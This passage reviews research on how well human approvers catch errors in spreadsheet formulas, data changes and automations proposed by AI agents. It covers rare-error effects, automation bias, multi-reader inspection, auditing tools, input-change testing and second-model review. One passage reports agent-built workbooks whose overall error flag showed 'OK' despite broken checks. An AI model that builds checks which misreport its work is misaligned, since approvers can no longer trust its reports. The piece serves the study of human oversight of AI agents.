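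This might happen because people become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before saying that they have found one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's threshold for saying "yes" rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from their surroundings hardly changed. Radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices.

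The true effect may be smaller. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. They tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. The difference matters for approval because someone who merely demands more evidence before rejecting a proposal should still reject a blatant error, but someone whose mind has wandered could miss even that.

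Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Without feedback, the effect can reverse in tasks where people sort items into categories. As examples of a category become rarer, people start to count borderline cases. An approver does both kinds of task, searching a sheet for anything odd and then deciding whether an odd formula counts as wrong. Since approvers get little feedback, the laboratory figures may overstate how much they would miss, and some might instead start rejecting proposals over trivial matters such as number formats.

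Rarity can still make people miss many targets when they get no feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew that only 10% were cancerous, got no feedback during the main part, and missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because most students tended to mistake cancerous cells for healthy ones.

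Nobody seems to have tested the effect directly on spreadsheet formulas. The search experiments used letters, shapes, objects, bags and medical images, where anyone who looks in the right place can see the target, but a condition missing from a formula can't be seen that way.

The closest evidence from code review is about what people expect to find, not how often it occurs. *Less is More* (2022) reports that developers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a security flaw as those without that instruction. The figure probably compares odds rather than probabilities, since more than half of all participants found at least one flaw, but the effect is large either way. Approvers who expect a proposal to be right may similarly look for things other than errors, such as whether the layout suits the report.

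*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have counted things that clinicians consider harmless. The comparison doesn't test whether approvers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because the share of faulty notes stayed the same. They probably do, but the size of the effect for formulas is unknown.

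### A thousand proposals

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. An approver who catches 60% of the errors lets 8 through, while one who catches 30% lets 14 through.

Checkers also object to things that are right. If the more careful approver rejects 5% of the 980 good proposals, that adds 49 mistaken rejections to the 12 correct ones, so 80% of the 61 rejections are mistaken. With a worse agent, a smaller share of the same approver's rejections would be mistaken.

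| Proposals that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good proposals rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 40 | 25% |
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 45 | 43% |
| 2% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 2 | 50 | 94% |

The approver's skill is the same in every row, but objecting becomes more discouraging as the agent improves. At a 2% error rate, four out of five objections lead to a search for an error that isn't there, and perhaps some embarrassment if a colleague has to wait. Meanwhile, the eight missed errors mostly go unreported. An approver would naturally conclude that they should trust the agent and object less.

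That lesson is even correct if approvers are judged by how many decisions they get right. The careful approver is right on 943 of the 1,000 proposals (931 good ones accepted and 12 bad ones rejected), while someone who accepts everything without looking is right on 980. But this is a poor way to judge an approver, because wrongly rejecting a good formula may waste ten minutes, while accepting a bad one may mean billing customers who have already paid. The lost ten minutes are still easier to notice than a wrong bill that nobody traces back to the formula.

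An approver who has gradually gone from catching 60% of errors to catching 30% would probably never find out. At 30 proposals a month, reviewing 1,000 takes nearly three years, and in that time the approver would miss only six more errors than before.

Mistaken rejections can introduce errors as well as waste time. If the approver "corrects" the 49 good proposals they rejected and gets a fifth of the corrections wrong, they create about ten new errors, which nearly cancels the benefit of the 12 they caught. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study sometimes noticed a real fault in a formula but repaired it incorrectly.

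Whether the careful approver's effort is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. At three minutes per proposal, reading all 1,000 takes 50 hours, and investigating 49 false alarms for ten minutes each takes another eight. That is nearly five hours for each error caught, which would be worth spending on a tax calculation but hard to justify for an office party guest list.

### Deferring to a machine

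An approver may also accept a wrong proposal because a machine made it, which is one form of automation bias. The other is failing to look for a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Panko cites a 2005 study by Galletta and colleagues as an early example of people following bad suggestions. Students who used a grammar checker wrote essays with poorer grammar than students who did not, often because they accepted its wrong suggestions.

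In a more recent experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants AI assistance (summarised in Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). On tasks that suited the AI, the assisted consultants were 25% faster. On a task the researchers had chosen because the AI did it badly, assisted consultants were still faster than those working alone, but 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

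This looks like automation bias, but Lijo gives another possible explanation. The consultants had little at stake, so even those who knew the AI was unreliable might not have bothered to check. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told people the AI's error rate, could distinguish the two explanations.

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a related theory, that overreliance depends on how people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. According to Sabouri and colleagues' summary, people tend to accept an AI's output when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth, and rely on it less when an explanation makes checking easier. On this theory, an approver would be more likely to approve a long nested formula without checking it than a short one, although the long one needs more checking.

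Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of agents' workbooks in which the overall error flag could show "OK" even though some of the checks behind it were broken, so an approver who trusted the flag would have no reason to look further. One flag counted cells containing "FAIL" but ignored those with an error code such as #VALUE!.

It is harder to say whether people defer more to an agent than to a colleague. Half of Sabouri and colleagues' 16 participants said they would follow an AI's statistical recommendation over their own hunch, but many people would also follow a colleague who was good at statistics. The consultants' experiment compared people with AI assistance to people without it, not to people with a colleague's draft. A fairer test would give approvers identical proposals and tell half the approvers that a colleague wrote them.

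### More than anyone can read

A colleague who takes a week to build a financial model produces one model to check that week, while an agent could build several in an afternoon. But inspection is exhausting, and Panko notes that software inspectors should stop after about an hour because they find far fewer errors when they go on longer.

The average task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* changes nearly 600 cells. Many of those are copies, and if the proportion of distinct formulas is the same as in the Dartmouth workbooks, a reviewer would have roughly 50 to 90 to read. At the inspectors' pace of about 100 lines an hour, that would take between half an hour and an hour, so one workbook could use up most of a session. Agents' work may also take longer to read than a colleague's, because Poeltl and colleagues found that on harder tasks the logic became long, nested formulas that were very hard to review.

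GDPval, a test in which AI does tasks from many professions, gives an idea of how long proper checking takes. Lijo calculates from its figures that the time experts need to review each output limits the possible speedup with GPT-5, a model from 2025, to 3.6 times, so checking takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand. An office that expects an agent to cut the time by 90% is therefore assuming that nobody will check its work that carefully.

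Volume matters much less when each proposal is a single formula. An approver who gets 30 short proposals a month has time to read them all, so the rarity of errors is probably a bigger problem for them than volume.

### The case that the precedent is too pessimistic

Most of these differences affect how many of an agent's errors an approver catches. But an office cares about how many errors remain, and a good agent with a weak approver may still leave fewer than a person working alone.

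Suppose an office worker who builds formulas unaided gets 5% of them wrong, even after their usual checking. If an agent gets a share *a* of formulas wrong and its approver catches a share *d* of those errors, a share *a*(1 − *d*) of the formulas will still be wrong. An approver who catches 30% of the errors can let the agent get up to 7.1% of formulas wrong without leaving more errors than the worker would. If the approver catches 60%, the limit is 12.5%. Even if the approver catches nothing, an agent that gets less than 5% wrong leaves fewer errors than the worker would.

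This is a strong argument, because the older research is at least as discouraging about the people who write spreadsheets as about those who check them. On short, self-contained questions, the best agents may already make fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise write the formulas. It is hard to tell whether this is also true for large workbooks. The best agent in *MBABench-2.0* got 59% of the medium and harder tasks numerically right, but Poeltl and colleagues did not measure how people would have done.

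One objection is that a better agent may lead people to check less. Lijo models this with a worker who searches a draft for an error and stops when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute. In his example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours.

| Drafts that are wrong | Time spent checking | Share of errors found | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
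|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Making the agent ten times more accurate, from 20% wrong to 2%, saves 12 minutes of checking but doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape. Fewer errors escape only when the agent is so accurate that checking isn't worth the time. The exact result depends on the model's assumptions, especially that the worker knows how often the agent is wrong. A worker who thinks a draft has a 2% chance of being wrong when the chance is really 20% would also save about 12 minutes, but would let ten times as many errors through. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so its results are still only predictions for people.

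Another objection is that people may use agents to produce more. If an agent cuts the errors per formula to a quarter but the office creates six times as many formulas, the total number of errors rises by half. That may still be worthwhile if the extra formulas are useful, but somebody has to deal with the extra mistakes.

To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign office workers to do the same ordinary tasks with or without an agent. The workers would complete the tasks as they normally do, and an auditor who didn't know which group had done each task would check the results for errors. Lijo proposes reporting the differences in both time spent and errors left in the finished work. If using the agent saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if correcting each extra error takes less than 600 minutes on average.

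The trial would need about 600 finished tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 2% one at the usual significance level, and more if some workers are much more careful than others. It should also record how serious each error is, since ten wrong labels may matter less than one customer billed twice. If the group with the agent left no more errors than the group without it, and no more serious ones, the weak checking that the older experiments measured would be much less worrying for that kind of work.

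## Which safeguards have been shown to reduce errors?

The safeguard with the best evidence is having several people inspect a spreadsheet, though that evidence comes mainly from one experiment with students and decades of practice in software companies. The next best supported is changing an input to check that the result changes as it should, though only by one small study. The evidence on spreadsheet-auditing software is contradictory, and little evidence supports formal sign-off by an organisation. Warning people about errors or making an agent pause at each step might help, but neither has clearly reduced the number of errors that remain.

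### Three readers instead of one

The inspection procedure dates from the 1970s. As Panko describes it, a team of three to eight people first goes through a program together line by line, so that everyone understands what each part is for. Each member then reads it alone for at most about an hour, at about 100 lines an hour, and writes down any errors. Finally, the team meets to combine the lists and decide which items are real errors and how serious they are, without trying to fix them.

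In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) tested this method with 60 information systems students. Each student first worked alone to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and then they inspected it again in 20 groups of three. Panko took steps to stop them rushing. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

The groups never found an error that all their members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found. The whole gain therefore came from combining three lists, which people can do without meeting. Software teams now usually pool their findings online. The opening meeting seems more useful. Panko cites an experiment by Joseph from 2000 that confirmed its importance for spreadsheets, especially those with complex logic.

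If all eight errors had been equally hard to find and the students had missed them independently, groups of three would have found 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The groups found 83%, which suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Panko's results would fit, for example, if each student found 96% of the easier half of the errors and 30% of the harder half.

| Readers | Easier half found | Harder half found | All errors found |
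|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | 51% | 75% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 66% | 83% |

The split is invented, but it is consistent with Panko's finding that groups helped most with the errors that were hardest to detect. Everyone inspected the same spreadsheet, so a different set of errors could have produced a larger or smaller gain.

Separate readers also make it possible to estimate how many errors are left. If one reader finds 6 errors, another finds 5, and 3 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3, or 10. The two readers have found 8 between them, so about 2 remain. The estimate is too low when some errors are much harder to find than others. With 100 errors split as in the table, two readers would find about 75 between them and estimate that 3 were left, when about 25 were.

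Inspecting a large spreadsheet properly takes many hours. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko put commercial inspections at about 50 hours per person, for teams of three to five. Software companies typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection. By the time they ship a program, the share of lines with errors has fallen from 2–5% to 0.1–0.2%. That reduction takes professionals several rounds of work and can't be credited to inspection alone.

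How much time extra readers spend for each additional error they find depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 20 out of 1,000 proposals are wrong and one reader needs 50 hours to read them all, three readers need 150 hours in total. At the rates in Panko's experiment, the extra 100 hours raise the number of errors found from about 13 to about 17, which is about 25 hours for each extra error. That is too much for most office work but could be worthwhile for a formula that calculates everyone's pay.

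An approver who clicks through proposals alone has none of the conditions that helped Panko's students, and even those students were overconfident when they inspected alone. The opening explanation is probably the condition most worth copying. It should come from the person who made the request, because an agent that misread the request will base its explanation on that misreading. An approver who spends a minute asking the manager what "owed" means could discover the missing condition in the invoice formula before opening a cell.

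Large workbooks are easier to inspect in parts. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, advises testing each module when its developer finishes it, before joining it to others. An approver could similarly ask an agent to stop for review after each sheet, so that later formulas are less likely to build on a wrong value.

### What auditing software catches

The worst result for auditing software is Aurigemma and Panko's count of five useful flags in 970 opportunities. The 970 is misleading because it counts each of 97 natural errors ten times, once for each of two programs run by five students, and a program should flag the same cells whoever runs it. All five useful flags came from one student. The programs therefore found at most five of the 97 errors, or about 5%, which is still far below the 56% that people found unaided.

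Software has done much better in other studies. Nixon and O'Hara tested four programs on a version of a company's spreadsheet that contained 17 planted errors. The programs detected between 27% and 84% of them, but Nixon both planted the errors and judged whether the programs had found them. In the Dartmouth audit of 50 workbooks, software caught 82% of the errors that the auditors found, but that percentage leaves out any errors that both the software and the auditors missed.

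Aurigemma and Panko suggest that planted errors are often the kind the programs look for, whereas most of the natural errors in their study were planning errors. They also didn't test the programs' maps, which show the layout of a sheet so that a formula unlike its neighbours stands out. Maps revealed 43% of the errors found in the Dartmouth audit.

A map could therefore help an approver find a number that an agent had typed into a column of formulas. It would not help with the invoice column, because every row there has the same incomplete formula. False alarms are another problem, and *Spreadsheet Guardian* (Kulesz, Käfer and Wagner, 2016) cites research in which around 90% of the findings from some automated checks were false.

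### Looking for suspicious data

Some software checks the data instead of the formulas. *CheckCell* (Berger, 2014) is an add-in that looks for values with an unusually large effect on a result. It recalculates the result thousands of times, each time filling the column with random draws from its original values. To test a value, it compares the original result with the recalculations that happened to leave that value out. If the original result would be very unusual among them, CheckCell highlights the value, and the user corrects it or marks it as right.

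This can catch mistakes that look ordinary. In Berger's example, somebody types an exam mark of 87 as 78, and the student fails the course. A mark of 78 is common, so a search for extreme values would miss the error.

CheckCell's overall results were poor. In tests on 61 spreadsheets with one simulated typing error at a time, it found 12% of the errors, and only 8% of its flags were right. A simpler search for extreme values found 16% of the errors, and 6% of its flags were right. But most of the errors hardly affected the spreadsheets' results. For the errors with the largest effects, a fifth of CheckCell's flags were right, against less than 4% for the simpler search. The tests also used a simulated user who recognised every error CheckCell flagged, and a real user might miss some.

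Berger also ran CheckCell on the spreadsheet behind a famous 2010 study of government debt and growth by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. CheckCell highlighted Norway's growth of 10.2% in 1946. The figure was right, but the spreadsheet gave that one year as much weight as 23 years of Canadian data, a flaw that other economists had found only by careful manual checking. The spreadsheet also left five countries out of some formulas, which CheckCell can't detect because it examines only values that a formula uses.

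The same limit applies to an agent's data operations. After an import, an approver could use this sort of ranking to choose which 20 of 5,000 values to compare with the original file, but not to discover that 200 rows were never imported.

### Changing an input to see what happens

An approver's most basic difficulty is not knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing gets around this by having the tester change an input and check whether the result responds as it should. *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?* (Poon, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the method with the sine function. Few people know the sine of 49 degrees, but it must equal the sine of 409 degrees, because adding 360 degrees makes a full turn. If a program gives different answers for the two angles, it has an error.

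On the invoice sheet, marking an unpaid invoice as paid should lower the total owed. The approver can check that without knowing the correct total or how to read an IF function.

Other faults need other changes. The table shows four changes applied to three versions of the column, all on 1 December. The first version lacks the condition for paid invoices. The other two include it, but one charges the fee for every 30 days and the other takes the amount from the row below when the fee applies. Row 3 is the unpaid invoice for 2,000, dated 1 October.

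| Change | What should happen | No condition for paid invoices | Fee every 30 days | Amount from row below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark row 3 as paid | Total falls | Fault shows: total stays at 4,440 | Looks right | Looks right |
| Date row 3 30 days earlier | Row 3 stays the same | Looks right | Fault shows: 2,200 becomes 2,300 | Looks right |
| Raise row 3 from 2,000 to 3,000 | Amount owed in row 3 rises | Looks right | Looks right | Fault shows: stays at 840 |
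| Double every amount | Total doubles | Looks right | Looks right | Looks right |

Each of the first three changes exposes one fault, but doubling every amount exposes none, although it may seem the most thorough test. An approver who tries one change and gets the expected result has ruled out few faults. Changes that reflect a business rule, such as what happens when a customer pays, seem best to try first because agents often misread requests.

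Poon and colleagues tested the method with five people who built spreadsheets at work but had no IT training. After an hour's instruction, the participants spent about an hour on each of five real spreadsheets with natural faults and listed 43 different ways the results should respond to changes. The researchers tried each one with five sets of random inputs. About a third exposed a fault, and together these exposed all six types of fault in the spreadsheets.

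These results are encouraging, especially since none of the participants had built the spreadsheets, so they were in much the same position as an approver. But the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that an hour of this method finds more errors than an hour of reading formulas. Each participant thought of only 43% of the list on average. The misuse of a built-in function apparently showed up under just one of the five changes suggested for that spreadsheet, so anyone who hadn't thought of that change would have missed the fault.

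The method should also work for automations, though nobody in the study tried it on one. Before approving the rule that puts late payers on hold, an approver could create a test customer with an overdue invoice, let the rule put the account on hold, and mark the invoice as paid. If the account stays on hold, the second rule, which should lift the hold, is missing.

### Rules that stay in the file

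Kulesz and colleagues propose that the few people willing to write test rules should store them in the spreadsheet so others can reuse them. Software then runs the rules in the background and warns anyone whose later changes break one. On the invoice sheet, a rule could require every row marked "Paid" to show zero in column F, and the agent's formula would break it immediately.

Kulesz and colleagues evaluated the technique with 29 end users and 42 computer science students, and report that it seems easy to learn and apply. After making changes, people whose spreadsheets had such rules also judged more realistically whether their work was correct than people who had only conventional automatic checks. More realistic confidence is valuable but, as with Panko's warning, it doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

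Stored rules could suit agents particularly well, because an approver who receives 30 proposals a month for the same workbook has to think of the paid invoices only once, and the rule then checks for them every time. But the rule covers only what its author remembered to include. Letting the agent write the rules saves effort, but an agent that takes "owed" to include paid invoices may write a rule that repeats the mistake in its formula.

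### Would a second model make the same mistakes?

An AI reviewer could read every proposal in seconds, so even a moderately good one would be worth having. Its value depends as much on which errors it finds as on how many. If an approver and an AI reviewer each find 60% of errors independently, they find 84% between them, but if they find exactly the same errors, the total stays at 60%.

The evidence on how well models find spreadsheet errors is not very encouraging, though newer models may do better. In the debugging tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the best model in March 2026 fully repaired only 12 of 100 faulty workbooks. Different models can also make the same mistake. In Poeltl and colleagues' test, seven agents gave the same wrong cash flow.

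One way to reduce the overlap between two models' errors is to give the second model the request and the data but not the first model's formula, and then compare their results. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong, and the second model agrees with 95% of the correct ones but also repeats half of the wrong ones. About 2.7% of the proposals on which the models agree would then be wrong.

| | Share of all proposals | Chance that the proposal is wrong |
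|---|---|---|
| Before the comparison | 100% | 5% |
| The two models disagree | 7% | 34% |
| The two models agree | 93% | 2.7% |

The approver could then concentrate on the 7% of proposals where the models disagree, which would contain half of the errors. Agreement is much less informative because it only roughly halves the risk of an error. These rates are invented, and the important one is how often the second model repeats the first model's wrong answer. Researchers could measure it by giving the same faulty proposals to the model that wrote them, a model from another company and office workers, then counting the errors that both reviewers in each pair missed.

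### The risk model that passed review

Organisations often respond to errors by requiring somebody else to approve the work. JPMorgan Chase had such a review in 2012, when its chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts.

The office had to keep its "value at risk" below a limit. This figure estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, leaving aside rare extremes. In January 2012 the office exceeded the limit four days in a row, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case. On 30 January it switched to a new model, and the figure immediately appeared to halve. The bank soon discovered that the new model had not been properly implemented and went back to the old one.

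In January 2013 the bank published a report by an internal task force. The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data between them by hand, according to the passage quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that an error in one formula lowered the calculated value at risk.

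The bank's Model Review Group had looked at how the model worked. It noted that the manual process was "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). But it doesn't seem to have examined the formulas closely, and the model went into use with an error in it. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* says that nobody had properly checked the formulas and that some of the inputs were out of date.

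The reviewers were also under pressure. A week before the switch, the trader who supervised the model's builder told him by email to "keep the pressure on" them. The task force found some evidence that they sped up their review as a result.

The report is the bank's account of its own failure. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, was suspicious of how closely the report's view of the chief executive matched the chief executive's own. An admission that the bank's review had failed is easier to believe than a finding that favours its chief executive, although a faulty spreadsheet is also convenient to blame. Managers and traders disregarded several other warning measures, so a correct formula might not have prevented the loss.

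This case shows that a review can look at how a spreadsheet works and still miss the error in it, though one case can't show how often that happens. An office that requires a manager's signature on every automation an agent proposes could easily miss errors in the same way, unless the manager has to do something specific, such as read the automation's conditions or try a test case.

The new model also produced the lower figure the office needed. When a new model halves the measured risk of the same portfolio, somebody should explain why before anyone relies on it. An approver should probably also ask for an explanation when an agent's formula produces the answer the manager was hoping for.

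### Spreadsheet standards and the evidence for them

Professional bodies such as the ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants in England and Wales, publish principles for good spreadsheet practice. This guidance usually covers how to lay out, document, protect and test a spreadsheet. The inspection experiments give some support to the testing advice. There is much less evidence for the rest, and Kulesz and colleagues say the effects of spreadsheet design and coding rules are mostly unknown.

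Panko argues that people should reject any remedy for spreadsheet errors that hasn't been rigorously proven safe and effective, just as they would reject an unproven medicine. He points out that remedies can have side effects. For example, a rule meant to prevent one kind of error may cause others by giving people more to think about.

This standard seems too strict for habits that take little time. Putting the 5% fee in its own labelled cell takes seconds and lets an approver see it without opening a formula, so there is little reason to wait for a trial. Panko's argument is stronger for time-consuming controls, which leave people less time for inspection.

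Laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the United States require companies to show that they have inspected the spreadsheets behind their financial figures. According to Kulesz and colleagues, companies often respond with software that lists all their spreadsheets and checks them automatically. This can satisfy a regulator, but automatic checks are bad at spotting formulas that run without errors but calculate the wrong thing. Kulesz and colleagues also cite studies in which people found ways around rules that they were forced to follow but thought were pointless.

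An agent could follow most layout standards, which might make its workbooks easier to inspect, but good formatting can also make people too confident in a spreadsheet.

### Matching the check to the proposal

Researchers tested checks on spreadsheets that people had built or on simulated errors, so applying any of those checks to an agent's work is partly an inference. The rows marked "inference" involve more of it, because they apply a check to a different kind of task or rest on individual cases.

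| Proposal | Check | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Single formula | Change an input and see whether the result moves as it should | Small study of real spreadsheets |
| Single formula with high stakes | Have two or three people read it separately after the requester explains its purpose | Experiment with students |
| Bulk data change | Look first at the values that most affect the results | Tests with simulated typing errors |
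| Bulk data change | Compare the number of rows before and after, and look at what was removed | Inference |
| Standing automation | Run it on invented cases, including one where its action should end | Inference |
| Standing automation | Store test rules that every later version must pass | Inference |
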